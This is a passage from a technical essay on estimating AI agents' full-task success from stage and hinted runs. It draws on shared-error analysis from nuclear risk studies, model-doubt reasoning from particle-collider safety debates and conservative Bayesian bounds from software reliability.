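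But hints can make an agent worse. *InnovatorBench* (2025) gave agents a correct solution to research tasks. The agents then scored higher at designing loss functions and rewards, but lower at constructing, filtering and augmenting data. The paper attributes the lower scores to weak coding, which made the agents fail when they tried to copy the solution exactly. In such cases, the success rate with the hint is not an upper limit on the unaided rate.

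Tasks that agents sometimes solve alone give some idea of the size of h. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 19% of website-attack tasks unaided and 36% when the first level of hints gave it the vulnerable web addresses. If finding the address were essential and the hint changed nothing else, h would be about 0.53 on average. For attacks that began after a break-in, information about the network's layout did not improve the average best-of-three result across models, which suggests a factor near 1. Neither figure applies to a task that the agent has never solved unaided, where h may be far smaller.

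The choice of control also matters, because extra text might help even without the crucial fact. *Visual Cipher Bench* (2026) tested three models on ten puzzles under four conditions: no hint, a description of how the puzzle represents its state, its central rule, and both. The description alone gave only a limited gain, so most of the improvement came from the rule. Even with the rule, the agents solved only 22% of logic puzzle runs, so finding the rule was not the only obstacle.

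A hint that contains several facts is harder to analyse. In *Memphis* (2026), a simulated task scored by the number of lamps per trial, a hint raised one agent's mean from 1.0 to 9.2. The hint covered where to buy parts, who could wire them and which stands worked well, and a single comparison cannot show how much each fact contributed. An analyst who needs a separate factor for each fact would have to test them separately.

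The timing of a hint also affects what a run contributes. *VisEscape* (2025), a test built on virtual escape rooms, gives a hint about the next checkpoint only after an agent has been stuck for at least 30 steps. The likelihood should include the steps without progress as unaided evidence and the rest of the run as hinted evidence, because counting the whole run as a hinted success would ignore the earlier failure. Prepared starts can also contain hints. As Peng and colleagues point out, telling an agent the goal of a stage gives it information, not just a different starting state.

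How much the unknown h matters depends on who will use the agent. If a likely user already knows what is in the hint, h is effectively 1, and the evaluator should use the hinted success rate directly.

### Partial models from 2025 and 2026

Several recent benchmarks record assistance but do not combine it with stage results in one probability model. *HAS-Bench* (2026) reports the share of tasks that an agent fails alone but completes once a human takes part, and separately the share of steps that the human contributes. *LLM-BabyBench* (2025) measures how often a model succeeds when a helper program supplies different numbers of subgoals, and summarises the results by the area under the curve. Like a bit count, this area can be the same for models with different unaided success rates. A model that succeeds half the time at every level of help has an area of 0.5 and an unaided success rate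 of one half. A model that always fails with less than half the maximum help and always succeeds with more has the same area, but its unaided success rate is zero.

The closest model for partial progress is in *Robot Tool Design from Scratch via Behavior-Aware Hierarchical Optimization* (2026), which describes a search that builds tools piece by piece and records how far each finished design gets through a series of milestones. For each partial design, the search puts a Beta prior on the chance of stopping at each milestone and updates it with results from the finished designs built from that partial design. It then multiplies the mean chances of continuing to estimate the chance that a new completion will succeed. An agent evaluator could use the same calculation to learn from full runs that stop at different stages, and could add likelihoods for assisted steps.

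In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) count each complete run as a success or failure, and separate the randomness of repeated runs from differences between tasks. This separation would also matter in a joined model, because more runs on the same tasks cannot show how well an agent does on other tasks.

Peng and colleagues compare stage runs with full runs using the horizon residual, the logarithm of the ratio of the success rate predicted from the stages to the rate in full runs. In their example, four stages with a success rate of 0.8 each predict 41%, but full runs succeed 10% of the time, so the residual is 1.41. An analyst could include the residual as an unknown in the joined posterior, allowing full runs to be harder or easier than predicted. No published model seems to combine stage runs, assisted runs and full runs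 of AI agents in this way. If the agent never completes a full run, the data cannot show how much harder than predicted full runs are, so the estimate of the residual depends mainly on its prior, like the estimate of h.

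## Identical valves in nuclear risk studies: when stage estimates share their errors

Multiplying the posterior means of several stages gives the mean of their product only if the errors in the stage estimates are unrelated. Nuclear engineers often cannot assume this. Suppose a cooling system has two motor-operated valves of the same type in parallel, so it fails only if both fail to open. One plant rarely has enough failures to estimate a separate rate for each valve, so analysts pool the records of many similar valves and use the same estimate for both. If that estimate is too low, it understates the failure rate of both valves.

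Apostolakis and Kaplan described this problem in 1981, and engineers now call it the state-of-knowledge correlation. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) uses data from the 1981 paper to show how large the error can be. The report is official guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs), which combine the failure probabilities of a plant's parts to estimate how often accidents will happen.

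### One failure rate for two valves

Write X for the unknown probability that a valve of this type fails to open. In the example, the mean of X is 0.0015. An analyst who treats the two valves as unrelated squares this mean and gets 2.25 in a million. But both valves have the same X, so the system fails with probability X², and by the definition of variance

E(X²) = E(X)² + Var(X)

The data give 6.0 in a million for E(X²), so the analyst's figure is too low by a factor of 2.7. The same mistake understates the variance of the system's failure probability by a factor of about 50. The error in the mean grows as more parallel valves share the rate. With four valves, the correct mean is E(X⁴), or 1.6 in a billion, which is 316 times the fourth power of 0.0015. If two valves were in series, so that either failure stopped the flow, sharing the rate would hardly change the mean failure probability,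 which would be 0.00299 with sharing and 0.00300 without.

A Monte Carlo simulation can account for the shared error by drawing one failure rate per repetition and using it for all valves of the same type, instead of drawing a separate rate for each valve. If two estimates share only part of their data, the mean of their product is the product of their means plus their covariance. When the two rates are equally uncertain and positively correlated, this covariance lies between zero and the variance of either rate. *Copula-Based Bayesian Reliability Analysis* models such cases with a copula, a function that joins two separate distributions into one with a chosen degree of dependence.

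Ignoring the correlation can also make an analyst overlook a combination of failures. PRA software drops combinations below a frequency threshold, for example one in a billion per year. If the two valves matter only after a fault that occurs 0.0003 times a year, the uncorrelated calculation gives 0.7 in a billion per year and the program drops the combination, although the correct figure of 1.8 in a billion is above the threshold.

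Including the correlation often has little effect on the estimate for a whole plant. *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification* (Choi, 2017) cites an industry review in which it made very little difference to the estimated frequency of core damage. Many combinations of failures contribute to that frequency, and few involve several components with the same data. Plants also collect records of their own equipment, which reduces the reliance on pooled data. A staged agent task has neither protection, and because its success probability is a single product, no unrelated contributions dilute a shared error.

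### Ten failures used four times

An AI evaluator would be in the engineers' position if a task had four similar stages and they tested only one of them. Ten failures and a uniform prior give that stage a Beta(1, 11) posterior with a mean of 1/12. If the evaluator uses this posterior for all four stages, the mean success rate for the task is the fourth moment:

E(p⁴) = (1 × 2 × 3 × 4) / (12 × 13 × 14 × 15) = 0.00073

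This is about 1 in 1,365. Multiplying four means of 1/12 gives 1 in 20,736, which is lower by a factor of 15.

Successes close the gap between the two figures, but further failures do not. After n failures, the ratio between them is 24(n + 2)³ / [(n + 3)(n + 4)(n + 5)], which rises towards 24 as n grows because the posterior narrows only in proportion to its mean. With 100 successes in 1,000 runs, ignoring the sharing between two stages understates the mean of the product by less than 1%.

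Phuong and colleagues ran each of the four stages ten separate times and recorded no successes. If all four stages had the same success probability, all forty failures would be evidence about that probability, and its posterior would be Beta(1, 41).

| Assumption about the four stages | Posterior mean for the task | 97.5% upper credible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rates, ten failures each | 1 in 20,736 | 1 in 2,700 |
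| One rate, ten failures in all | 1 in 1,365 | 1 in 152 |
| One rate, forty failures in all | 1 in 149,000 | 1 in 18,200 |

Assuming a shared rate therefore raises the estimate when the evaluator reuses the same evidence for every stage, but lowers it when each stage has its own evidence. A shared rate is plausible for valves from the same factory, but an evaluator has less reason to assume one for finding a weakness in a network and copying files from it.

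### Uncertain rates and linked events

The valves in this example share a failure rate, but nothing makes them fail together. If the engineers knew the rate exactly, the variance would be zero and they could square the rate. Even then, squaring it would be wrong if a flood could disable both valves. Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, calls two items positively dependent when the failure of one makes the failure of the other more likely. Zio (2025) lists several sources of such dependence in nuclear plants, including fires and earthquakes, shared electrical buses, and physical interactions in which one failure causes another.

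Stage successes can depend on each other in the same way. In the earlier two-stage case from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, a hidden condition holds in a share r of campaigns, and every attempt at either stage succeeds if it holds and fails if it doesn't. The whole task then succeeds with probability r, but multiplying the stage rates from fresh runs gives r², even if the evaluator has measured those rates precisely.

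Under the Beta(1, 11) posterior, the mean probability that all four stages succeed is 1 in 1,365 when independent stages share one uncertain rate p, but 1 in 12, the mean of p itself, when one hidden condition decides all four.

An evaluator can correct for a shared rate using only the stage data, because it is clear which estimates use the same runs. The evaluator cannot detect a hidden condition from those data. Only the assumption that the probability of success is capped after every history rules one out.

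### Bounds without independence

Some protection remains even if the stages depend on each other in an unknown way. An agent that completes the task has passed every stage, so it cannot complete the task more often than it passes any one of them. Therefore

P ≤ the smallest of p₁, p₂, …, p_k

whatever the dependence. The hidden condition attains this bound, so without further assumptions no lower bound is possible. The inequality requires only that real attempts, taken all together, pass each stage no more often than runs from the prepared start do. It does not require a cap after every possible history.

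For the forty failures, the evaluator needs an upper limit on the smallest stage probability. If that probability is m, all four stages have success probabilities of at least m, so the probability that all forty runs fail is at most (1 − m)^40. Setting this bound equal to 2.5% gives an upper limit on m of 0.088, or about 1 in 11.

If only one stage has no successes, the other stages contribute nothing to the limit. For a stage chosen in advance, ten failures and no successes give a limit of 0.308. If the evaluator picks the stage after seeing the results, the limit rises to 0.397, because any of the four stages could have had no successes by chance.

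The bound of Bishop and Povyakalo, described earlier, is almost the same. To derive it, they assign a probability to every combination of component failures, keep all assignments under which the failure-free record has probability of at least α, and look for the highest probability of system failure. Because −ln(1 − q) is never less than q, every assignment they keep satisfies

n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + … ≤ ln(1/α)

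where qᵢ is the failure probability of component i and nᵢ the number of tests it passed. Putting probability on a combination uses up this allowance in proportion to the total number of tests on its components. The worst case therefore puts everything on the combination with the fewest tests, N_min in all, and the system bound is ln(1/α)/N_min. For the forty failures, this gives 0.092. They also show that the exact limit is never below 1 − α^(1/N_min), which is 0.088 here.

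If an agent could finish a task by passing any two of three stages, each with ten failures, N_min would be 20 and the bound would be 0.18. Spreading the success probability equally over the three possible pairs would give the same bound as putting it all on one pair.

Many evaluators will find 1 in 11 too pessimistic and the joint limit under independence, 1 in 16,600, too optimistic. Software engineers have looked for bounds in between. In *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, Littlewood and Povyakalo study a system with two channels that fails only if both do. They base their bounds on the assessor's probability that joint failures are no worse than independence would imply. In an agent test, the assessor would have to estimate the probability that success at one stage does not raise the chance of success at the next.

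### What agent tests share

The bound of 1 in 11 holds for any dependence between the stages of a real attempt, but it still assumes the forty test runs are independent. Agent tests often violate this assumption because many runs use the same materials.

All ten runs at a stage may begin from the same prepared starting point. If the person who built it forgot to save a password, every run fails for that reason. The same prompt wording may appear at all four stages, so a misleading instruction can lower every stage's success rate. Every run also usually uses the same scaffold, the software around the model. The test should measure the scaffold's weaknesses if the deployed agent will use the same scaffold, but they become a shared error if a user could replace it with a better one.

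A faulty automatic grader causes a similar problem. If it misses one success in five at each of four stages, each estimated stage rate is 80% of its true value, and the product is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of its true value.

Shared errors also accumulate faster than independent ones. If each of k stage estimates has the same relative standard error e, and each pair of estimates has correlation ρ, then to first order

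relative variance of the product = k × e² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

If each of four stage estimates has a relative standard error of 20%, that of their product is 40% when the errors are independent. It is 63% when the correlation between errors is 0.5 and 80% when the errors are fully shared.

### Estimating the correlation from clustered runs

An evaluator can measure some of this sharing by preparing several starts for the same stage and making several runs from each. Runs from one start form a cluster. The intraclass correlation, again written ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs in the same cluster. It is zero if the start makes no difference and one if the start decides the outcome. With m runs per cluster, the variance of the overall success rate is

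1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what it would be for independent runs.

Suppose an evaluator makes ten runs from each of ten starts, and the numbers of successes are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 7 and 8. The overall rate is 0.3. If all runs were independent, the counts would have a variance of about 10 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 2.1. The observed variance is 8.0, which is 3.8 times as large, so ρ, the correlation between runs from the same start, is about 0.3. The 100 runs therefore give about as much information about the overall rate as 26 independent runs, and the standard error of that rate is 0.089 instead of 0.046.

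Success rates vary between individual starting points by much more than this standard error. With an overall rate of 0.3 and ρ of 0.3, their standard deviation is about 0.25. An evaluator worried about a user finding an especially favourable starting point needs this standard deviation, because the standard error describes only the uncertainty about the average.

More runs from the same starting points soon stop helping. With c clusters, the equivalent number of independent runs cannot exceed c/ρ. In the "agent script" task of Højmark and colleagues, the 100 runs at the second stage shared seven starting points. If ρ was 0.3 there too, those runs were equivalent to about 20 independent runs, and a million runs from the same seven starting points would have been equivalent to about 23.

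The next table applies this to ten failures at each of four stages. It assumes that success rates vary between prepared starts according to a Beta distribution with ρ = 0.5 and each stage has its own starts. The limits are for the average success rate over all the starts the evaluator could have prepared.

| Prepared starts at each stage | Runs from each start | 97.5% upper limit, one stage | Joint 97.5% upper limit, four stages |
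|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.308 | 1 in 16,600 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.402 | 1 in 5,400 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.614 | 1 in 780 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.839 | 1 in 144 |

The last column also assumes that favourable conditions at one stage do not make them more likely at the next. Even so, using a single start per stage raises the limit more than 100-fold with the same number of runs. Preparing ten different starts takes more work, but it makes the runs at a stage independent tests of the average, provided they share nothing else.

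An evaluator cannot estimate ρ from a record with no successes. Every cluster has a success rate of zero, which would happen with any correlation if successes were rare enough. The evaluator has to estimate ρ from an easier stage, or from a stronger model that sometimes succeeds at the same stage, and assume that the value applies to the original model and stage.

### When more failures make the estimate worse

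*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives bounds for software that has passed every test, accounting for the assessor's doubts about whether the tests are independent. A small example shows how much such doubts can matter for an agent that fails every run.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the runs at a stage are copies, which must all have the same outcome, and a 90% chance that they are independent. The stage probability has a uniform prior in both cases. Averaged over that prior, the probability of n failures in a row is 1/2 if the runs are copies and 1/(n + 1) if they are independent, so each failure after the first makes it more likely that the runs are copies.

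| Failures in a row | Probability that the runs are copies | Posterior mean of the stage probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.333 |
| 5 | 25% | 0.190 |
| 10 | 38% | 0.178 |
| 20 | 54% | 0.200 |
| 100 | 85% | 0.284 |

The estimate falls until about the ninth failure, then rises back towards 1/3, its value after the first failure. By the hundredth failure, the evaluator is fairly sure that the runs are copies and that the test has produced only one independent result.

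The rise depends on the uniform prior, under which a very low success rate is improbable. An evaluator who already expected the agent to fail would find a hundred failures less suspicious. Varying the prepared start, the prompt and the tools between runs is a better solution than changing the prior, because it makes copies less plausible.

### What hierarchical models add

The earlier table on the forty failures assumed either four unrelated stage rates or one common rate. A hierarchical model falls between these extremes, at a point that depends partly on the data. It gives each stage its own success probability but treats these probabilities as draws from a common distribution, which the analyst also estimates. Each stage's estimate moves towards the average of all the stages if they look alike, and depends mostly on that stage's own runs if they look different.

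A simplified version uses only the two extremes, giving equal prior probability to one common rate and to four separate rates, with uniform priors on the rates in either case. The forty failures have a probability of 1/41 under a common rate and (1/11)⁴, or 1/14,641, under separate rates. The data therefore favour a common rate by 357 to one, and the posterior mean success rate for the task is about 1 in 146,000.

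For the mixed record of 10, 7, 0 and 2 successes in ten runs per stage, the same calculation favours separate rates by about 68,000 to one. The estimate for the task stays at the 1 in 79 given by unrelated uniform priors.

When all four stages have zero successes, pooling makes the agent look about seven times less capable than separate rates do. The evaluator should be wary of this, because the stages are alike only in being too hard for ten runs to measure. One could have a success probability of 0.1 and another of one in a million. The forty failures favour a common rate so strongly mainly because four low rates are unlikely under four separate uniform priors. A careful evaluator would report the result with and without pooling.

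Hierarchical models are more useful where the agent has some successes. An analyst can add a level for each source of variation, much as Milletarì and Kundu do for complete runs. The model groups runs by prepared start, starts by stage, and stages by task, and estimates how much each level contributes to the variation. These estimates show whether the next hour of testing should go into more runs, more starts or more tasks.

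However, each level needs several members. Data from only one scaffold and one grader cannot be used to estimate how much a different scaffold or grader would change the results. Detecting a hidden condition that links the stages of a real attempt also requires test runs that continue from one stage into the next, no matter how many levels there are.

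## Safety estimates for particle colliders: when the model behind a small number may be wrong

Test runs may be unable to reveal a hidden condition that links the stages, but an evaluator can judge how likely one is and include that doubt in the final figure. Philosophers have proposed the same for the risk that a particle collider destroys the Earth. Critics of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in the United States and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva feared that collisions might create a black hole or "strange matter" that would consume the planet. Physicists calculated that the risk was tiny. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that such a calculation gives only the probability of disaster assuming that its argument is sound.

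### Two ways for a disaster to happen

Write X for the disaster and A for the soundness of the argument. By the rules of probability,

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report estimates only P(X|A), the probability of disaster given that its argument is sound. Suppose that estimate is one in a billion, but the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The total probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Doubt about the argument could in principle lower an estimate too, but when the estimate is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher.

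Ord and colleagues collect error rates from other fields to judge how often arguments fail. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1% to 2% of cases. None of these rates measures how often a risk assessment reaches the wrong conclusion, since many errors are harmless and others are never discovered. But they make it hard to defend an estimate far below 1 in 1,000 for the chance that an argument fails.

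The RHIC assessment is a closer comparison. One analysis put the risk from strange matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument had around 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the case for safety. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but people can only observe a planet that has survived, however rare survival is. Correcting for this gave a limit of one in a trillion per year, lower than the earlier figure. A flawed argument can therefore still have a true conclusion, which is why the formula needs P(X|not A) as well as P(not A).

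*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who had worked on the LHC's safety spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the assessment has even a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, nearly all of the upper limit on the risk comes from that chance, and replacing 10⁻⁴⁰ with 10⁻²⁰ would make almost no difference to the limit.

### The forty failures with model doubt

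For the record of ten failures at each of four stages, X is success in one full run. A is the condition set by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, that the measured stage rates cap the agent's success probability whatever has happened earlier. The upper limit is 1 in 16,600 if A holds, and 1 in 11 if the stages may depend on each other in any way. If an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that A fails, the combined figure is

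0.95 × 1/16,600 + 0.05 × 1/11 ≈ 1/220

Almost 99% of this figure comes from the fallback. The figure combines a degree of belief (the 5%) with two confidence limits, so it has no guaranteed error rate. It bounds the chance of success in the next full run for someone who accepts both limits as true and is 95% sure of the stage model.

The next table shows how the combined figure changes with the evidence if the doubt stays at 5%. All limits are at 97.5% confidence.

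| Evidence | Limit if the stage model holds | Fallback limit | Combined figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 failures at each of 4 stages | 1 in 16,600 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 224 |
| 5 failures at each of 8 stages | 1 in 276 million | 1 in 11 | 1 in 227 |
| 15 failures at each of 4 stages | 1 in 79,100 | 1 in 17 | 1 in 334 |
| 10 failures at each of 6 stages | 1 in 22 million | 1 in 17 | 1 in 335 |
| 35 failures at each of 4 stages | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 38 | 1 in 769 |
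| 10 failures at each of 4 stages and 100 failed full runs | 1 in 16,700 | 1 in 38 | 1 in 737 |

Dividing the same forty failures among eight stages lowers the main limit by a factor of more than 16,000 but barely changes the combined figure. If the extra prepared starts raised the doubt from 5% to 6%, the combined figure would rise to about 1 in 190. Additional failures do help, but only in proportion to their total number, which determines the fallback.

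Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, find the same pattern in aircraft certification. If an assessor is 99% sure that a new aircraft type crashes at most once in a billion flights, and certain that it crashes at most once in 1,000, the combined upper limit on the crash risk is about 1 in 100,000 per flight. Proving a rate even lower than one in a billion would not reduce the risk of the early flights.

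In the table, a failed stage run lowers the combined figure about as much as a failed full run, but that changes if the prepared starts may be misleading. Suppose the evaluator assigns 95% probability to the stage model, 4% to unknown dependence between stages, and 1% to the prepared starts being harder than real attempts. In this last case, the stage failures set no limit, so the fallback is 1 and the combined figure for the forty failures is 1 in 74. Another 100 stage failures lower it only to 1 in 91, while 100 failed full runs lower it to 1 in 685.

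An evaluator can also reduce the doubt itself. Lowering it from 5% to 1% with the original forty failures gives a combined figure of 1 in 1,063. Reaching the same figure with the doubt still at 5% would take about 195 failures. One way to reduce the doubt is to run the same stages on a stronger model that sometimes completes the task, and check that the product of its stage rates is not below its success rate in full runs.

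Ord and colleagues distinguish between errors in the background theory, in the model built from it and in the calculation. For the forty failures, the theory is ordinary probability and anyone can check the calculation, so most of the doubt concerns the model. Their example of a bad model comes from the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The designers understood the physics but had left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Leaving a route to success out of the model for the forty failures would be the same type of mistake.

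### Believing a limit and nothing more

The combined figure treats both limits as true, but a 97.5% limit has a 2.5% chance of being wrong. Nuclear regulators faced a similar problem when they licensed the computerised protection system of Sizewell B. The original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 emergencies, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported it, so the regulators settled for one in 1,000. Part of the reasoning seems to have been that anyone fairly confident of the stronger claim could treat the weaker one as certain.

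Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, ask when this reasoning is justified. Suppose someone believes with probability 1 − x that an unknown rate is at most y, and believes nothing else about it. In the worst case consistent with this belief, the rate is exactly y with probability 1 − x and exactly 1 with probability x. The probability of the event on the next attempt is then

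y × (1 − x) + 1 × x = x + y − xy

This is Ord and colleagues' formula with P(X|not A) set to 1. It is symmetric in x and y, so the result can never be smaller than x, however small y is. An assessor who believes the probability is 1 in 10,000 must be 99.91% sure of that belief to support a claim of 1 in 1,000.

The credible limit of 1 in 2,700 for the forty failures is a belief of this kind, with x = 2.5%. On its own it supports a figure of only 1 in 39. Replacing it with 1 in 16,600 gives 1 in 40, and so does replacing it with zero. (A 97.5% confidence limit is not strictly a 97.5% belief, but many readers will treat it as one.)

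Part of this severity comes from the choice of confidence level. At 99.95% confidence, the joint limit for the forty failures is about 1 in 1,115. Someone who treats that level as a degree of belief gets 1 in 716 from the same formula. For this purpose, a higher confidence level is much more useful, even though it weakens the limit.

### When the worst case is too severe

The worst case puts all the remaining doubt on an agent that always succeeds. This is too severe if the evaluator knows more about the possible rates than a single limit. For example, an evaluator who accepts the uniform stage priors has a full posterior distribution, with a mean of 1 in 20,736, more than 500 times lower than 1 in 39. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes the general method, conservative Bayesian inference, which finds the worst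 result among all priors that fit what the assessor is willing to state. As those statements come closer to specifying a single prior, the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer.

New full runs also relax the bound, because an agent that always succeeds cannot fail even once. After n failures, the doubt x does the most harm at some intermediate rate z. A high rate would make the failures too improbable, and a low one would add little risk. By Bayes' theorem, the probabilities of the rates y and z are then in the ratio v to w, where

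v = (1 − x)(1 − y)^n and w = x(1 − z)^n

The worst-case probability of success in the next run is the largest value, over all z, of

(vy + wz) / (v + w)

The worst z is close to 1/(n + 1). The table applies this to an evaluator who is 95% sure, from the stage tests, that the agent succeeds at most once in 16,600 attempts, and who then makes full runs that all fail.

| Failed full runs | Worst-case probability of success in the next run |
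|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 20 |
| 10 | 1 in 535 |
| 100 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 12,600 |

After 100 failed full runs, this figure is much lower than the earlier 1 in 737, which kept the probability that the model is wrong at 5% and set the fallback success rate at its upper limit of 1 in 38. An agent with that success rate would fail 100 times in a row only 7% of the time, so updating with Bayes' theorem greatly reduces the probability assigned to that rate.

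The worst case never drops below y, here 1 in 16,600, however many runs succeed. Bishop and colleagues regard this as too conservative, since most people would eventually believe in a lower rate. The bound can fall further if the assessor gives some probability to a rate of exactly zero. In one of their examples, an assessor is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in 2,000 uses. After 100 uses without failure, the worst case is about 1 in 1,860. If the assessor assigns 90 of those 99 percentage points to the system having no faults at all, the worst case is 1 in 12,500. Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, use this kind of prior confidence to explain how regulators can certify aircraft that no one could test for long enough.

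For an agent, a rate of zero means the task is impossible for it, perhaps because every route requires a tool it can't access. Repeated failure alone is not a good reason to believe this, because the failures would count twice, in the prior and in the data.

### Is the doubt just a guess?

Nobody can measure the 5% doubt, but leaving it out amounts to setting it to zero, which is a less plausible guess. The conclusion also does not depend on the exact value. For the forty failures, a doubt of 1% gives 1 in 1,063 and a doubt of 20% gives 1 in 57. The main limit contributes more than the fallback only if the doubt is below about 0.07%.

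Ord and colleagues apply the objection to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value, the estimate in their example would still rise from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

Past cases can also replace some of the guesswork. Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to study how often safety claims have been wrong, and by how much. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, shows how to use such a record. As an illustration, if 90% of newly certified airliner types crash at most once in 10 million flights and 10% crash once in 100 flights, a passenger on a new type faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000. The limit of 1 in 11 is an example of the kind of "backup claim" Strigini also recommends, a weaker limit that would still hold if the main argument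 failed.

The only comparable record for stage estimates is the ten-task experiment of 2024. When only the final answer counted, at least four products in that experiment were too low by more than chance would explain, which suggests that 5% is optimistic. But most of those products were too low by less than a factor of two, whereas the fallback assumes an error of a factor of about 1,500.

### When caution piles up

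Another objection is that making a pessimistic assumption at every step produces a useless number, and this does happen. For the evaluator who is 95% sure of a rate of at most 1 in 16,600 and knows nothing else, the worst case for one run is 5%. Treating 100 runs as independent, each with a 5% chance, gives a 99.4% probability of at least one success. But the evaluator is 95% sure that the rate is low for all the runs, so the worst case for the whole series is only 5.6%. Bishop and colleagues warn against carrying a bound from one question over to another in this way, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) adds that no single prior is the worst for every question. An assessor can avoid the problem by finding the worst case once, for the quantity that matters to the decision.

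Caution can also make testing pointless, as in the earlier example of runs that might be copies. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), software assessors who start with weak evidence can face the same problem.

Safety cases for AI, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to deploy, have the same difficulty. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) estimated confidence in one part of an argument about cyberattacks, the claim that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. They assigned illustrative probabilities to the claim's seven components. Multiplying these gave a confidence of 0.2. Subtracting the sum of the doubts (1 minus each probability) from 1 gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero. For 95% confidence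 in the claim, each component would need a probability of about 99.3%.

The paper lists independence among the assumptions of both methods, but only multiplication needs it. The other method adds the doubts about each component. The chance that at least one component is wrong cannot exceed this sum, so the method gives a valid lower limit on confidence under any dependence. Low confidence in an argument does not necessarily mean high risk. At a confidence of 0.2, P(not A) can be as high as 0.8, but the developer still has to multiply this by the chance of harm if the argument fails.

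In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) propose a new way to calculate confidence that uses how an argument divides its claims. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) ask developers to list every simplification in a safety case and justify each one as "true enough" for the decision. They tried this on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. For the forty failures, such a list would include the fixed order of the stages, the single route to success, the prepared starts and the independence of the runs. The evaluator could state, next to each simplification, the limit that would remain if it were false.
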